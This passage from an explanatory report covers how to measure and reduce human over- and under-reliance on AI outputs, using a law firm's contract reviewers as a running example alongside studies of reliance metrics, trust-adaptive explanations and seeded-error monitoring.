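| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
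| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

In the second row, a good decision counts as appropriate reliance under one view and over-reliance under another, so results reported with the same word may not be comparable.

The appropriateness view has two main measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the AI's answer when it is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

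These measures can reveal differences that the traditional one hides. Suppose two reviewers each accept 30 of the AI's 60 wrong risk assessments, so both have over-reliance of 50%. The first reviewer had made the same mistake at first in 24 of those 30 cases. She was right at first in the other 36 and kept her answer in 30 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 83%. The second was right at first in all 60 but switched to the wrong assessment in 30, so her relative self-reliance is 50%. The first reviewer needs help with the law, perhaps from a senior colleague, while the second needs a display that is less persuasive when the AI is wrong.

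To learn this, the firm could collect first answers for a small sample. The traditional shares are more practical for everything else, and they include every error that reaches a client.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and with the better of two simple policies: always following the AI or always following the person's first answer.

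Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. They found that people followed the AI too often, but that this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases. The original researchers had suspected that over-reliance was why explanations hadn't improved results. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the people's answers, so no display could have made the two together much better than the AI alone.

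The firm can roughly make this split by calculating what each display would have cost if reviewers had accepted the same number of assessments but chosen them perfectly. With the old display, reviewers accepted 162 assessments, so at least 22 had to be wrong, which accounts for 198 of the 338 units of cost. The other 140 came from choosing badly. With the suspicious display, only 5 of the 305 units came from the number accepted and 300 came from choosing badly, so telling those reviewers to be more or less strict would hardly help, and they need better information about which assessments are wrong.

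This split helps find what is wrong with one display, but it shouldn't be used to rank displays. Reviewers using the informative display lose 180 units to bad choices, more than those using the old one, even though they are better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

### Keeping the test running

A display that works in its first month may not work in its sixth. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies measure single interactions, so researchers know little about how reliance develops. The firm can keep seeding a few errors after the test ends. With 20 reviewers and one seeded error each per week, it would collect about 97 in five weeks.

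Reviewers may stop reading the confidence signal, which the firm can detect by comparing acceptance rates between confidence bands. If reviewers accept 85% of "high" assessments and 40% of "low" ones in the first month, but 80% and 70% in the sixth, the signal has lost most of its influence. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of an AI adviser in clinics, used a related measure, the number of visits in which the tool's final warning was still red. The firm could similarly count the "low" assessments that reviewers accept without opening the contract.

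Reviewers may also gradually accept more of the AI's output, because they hear about only one kind of mistake. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, points out that screeners learn when they have wrongly rejected a genuine ID, because its owner can produce other proof, but may never learn that they accepted a fake. Contract reviewers have the same problem, so after the comparison of displays, the firm should tell them about each seeded error they missed.

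A model update can make the track record wrong without changing how reviewers behave. Suppose reviewers check 500 dates a week, accepting every right date and 80% of wrong ones, and an update raises the error rate on dates from 2% to 8%. Accepted errors rise from 8 to 32 a week, but overall acceptance falls only from 99.6% to 98.4%, which nobody is likely to notice. Seeded errors based on the old model's mistakes won't reveal the change either. The firm has to audit the new model's output and then base new seeded errors on the mistakes it finds.

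### Systems that adapt to the reviewer's trust

A system could adapt its display to how much each reviewer trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

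The researchers then had the AI explain its answer only when trust was below 5. In those moments, under-reliance fell by 13% to 31% and accuracy rose by 10% to 19%. When trust was above 8, the AI instead gave reasons why it might be wrong, which cut over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing either kind of explanation all the time helped less and sometimes did harm. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but when trust was low, a message that the AI was thinking made little difference.

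Most of these experiments used a simulated AI. In one with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 30 people per group, adapting the explanations had similar effects:

| Measure | No adaptation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

A weakness of the comparisons is that the explanations may have changed people's later trust, so the moments of high or low trust in the two groups may have involved different people or problems.

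A law firm would also struggle to copy the method, because reviewers would have to rate their trust after every output and they rarely learn the right answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from earlier interactions instead, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and no method reliably identified high or low trust.

A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for whether the trust is deserved. A reviewer who rates her trust in the date extractions at 9 out of 10 is about right, and giving her reasons to doubt each date would waste her time. The system should compare her trust with the error rate for that task type.

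*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a system that scores a person's trust in a chatbot and the chatbot's trustworthiness separately, and reacts when the two scores differ too much. Its test, in which fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks over a total of 144 steps, shows how such a comparison can go wrong.

The chatbot's score started at 0.925, its result on the general benchmark MMLU, while people's trust scores started at 0.66 on average. The software therefore reported too little trust in all 15 sessions before anyone had used the chatbot. The gap was large enough to trigger a reaction on 103 of the 144 steps. The researchers had made the software most sensitive for legal tasks, but it reacted least often on them because the gaps were smaller.

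The most common reaction when people seemed to trust the chatbot too much was a fixed message asking them to verify its output. This had little effect, and when people saw only this message, their trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, and observers adjusted the chatbot's score by hand, so it can't show which reactions work. It still shows why such a system should start from an audit of the task type and report no mismatch until that audit exists.

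### Finding the fault

Most faults in a design leave a pattern in the records described above:

| Fault | How it shows in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The display only spreads suspicion | Reviewers reject more right and more wrong outputs, and their AUROC doesn't rise | Find a signal that ranks answers better |
| The signal is uninformative | Reviewers follow the bands, but the share right is about the same in each | Remove the bands and show only the track record |
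| Reviewers no longer read the signal | Acceptance rates in the "high" and "low" bands converge over time | Use fewer bands, each with its own action |
| Reviewers doubt outputs but accept them | They accept outputs that they rate as unlikely to be right | Make checks quicker and count them as part of the work |
| Reviewers can't correct what they catch | Many replacements are wrong | Send doubtful cases to a senior lawyer |
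| Reviewers miss omissions | They catch fewer seeded omissions than seeded false statements | Add a list of expected terms to fill in from the contract |
| Trust carries over between task types | Reviewers accept more wrong risk assessments just after a batch of dates | Show the track record when the task type changes |
| The track record is out of date | A new audit gives an error rate outside the range shown | Show "Not yet measured on the current version" until the new audit is large enough |
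| The test flatters the display | Reviewers catch more seeded errors than real ones of the same type | Seed fewer and less obvious errors |
| The display costs more than a simple policy | Accepting or rejecting everything would have been cheaper | Adopt that policy for the task type, or for the bands where it is cheaper |
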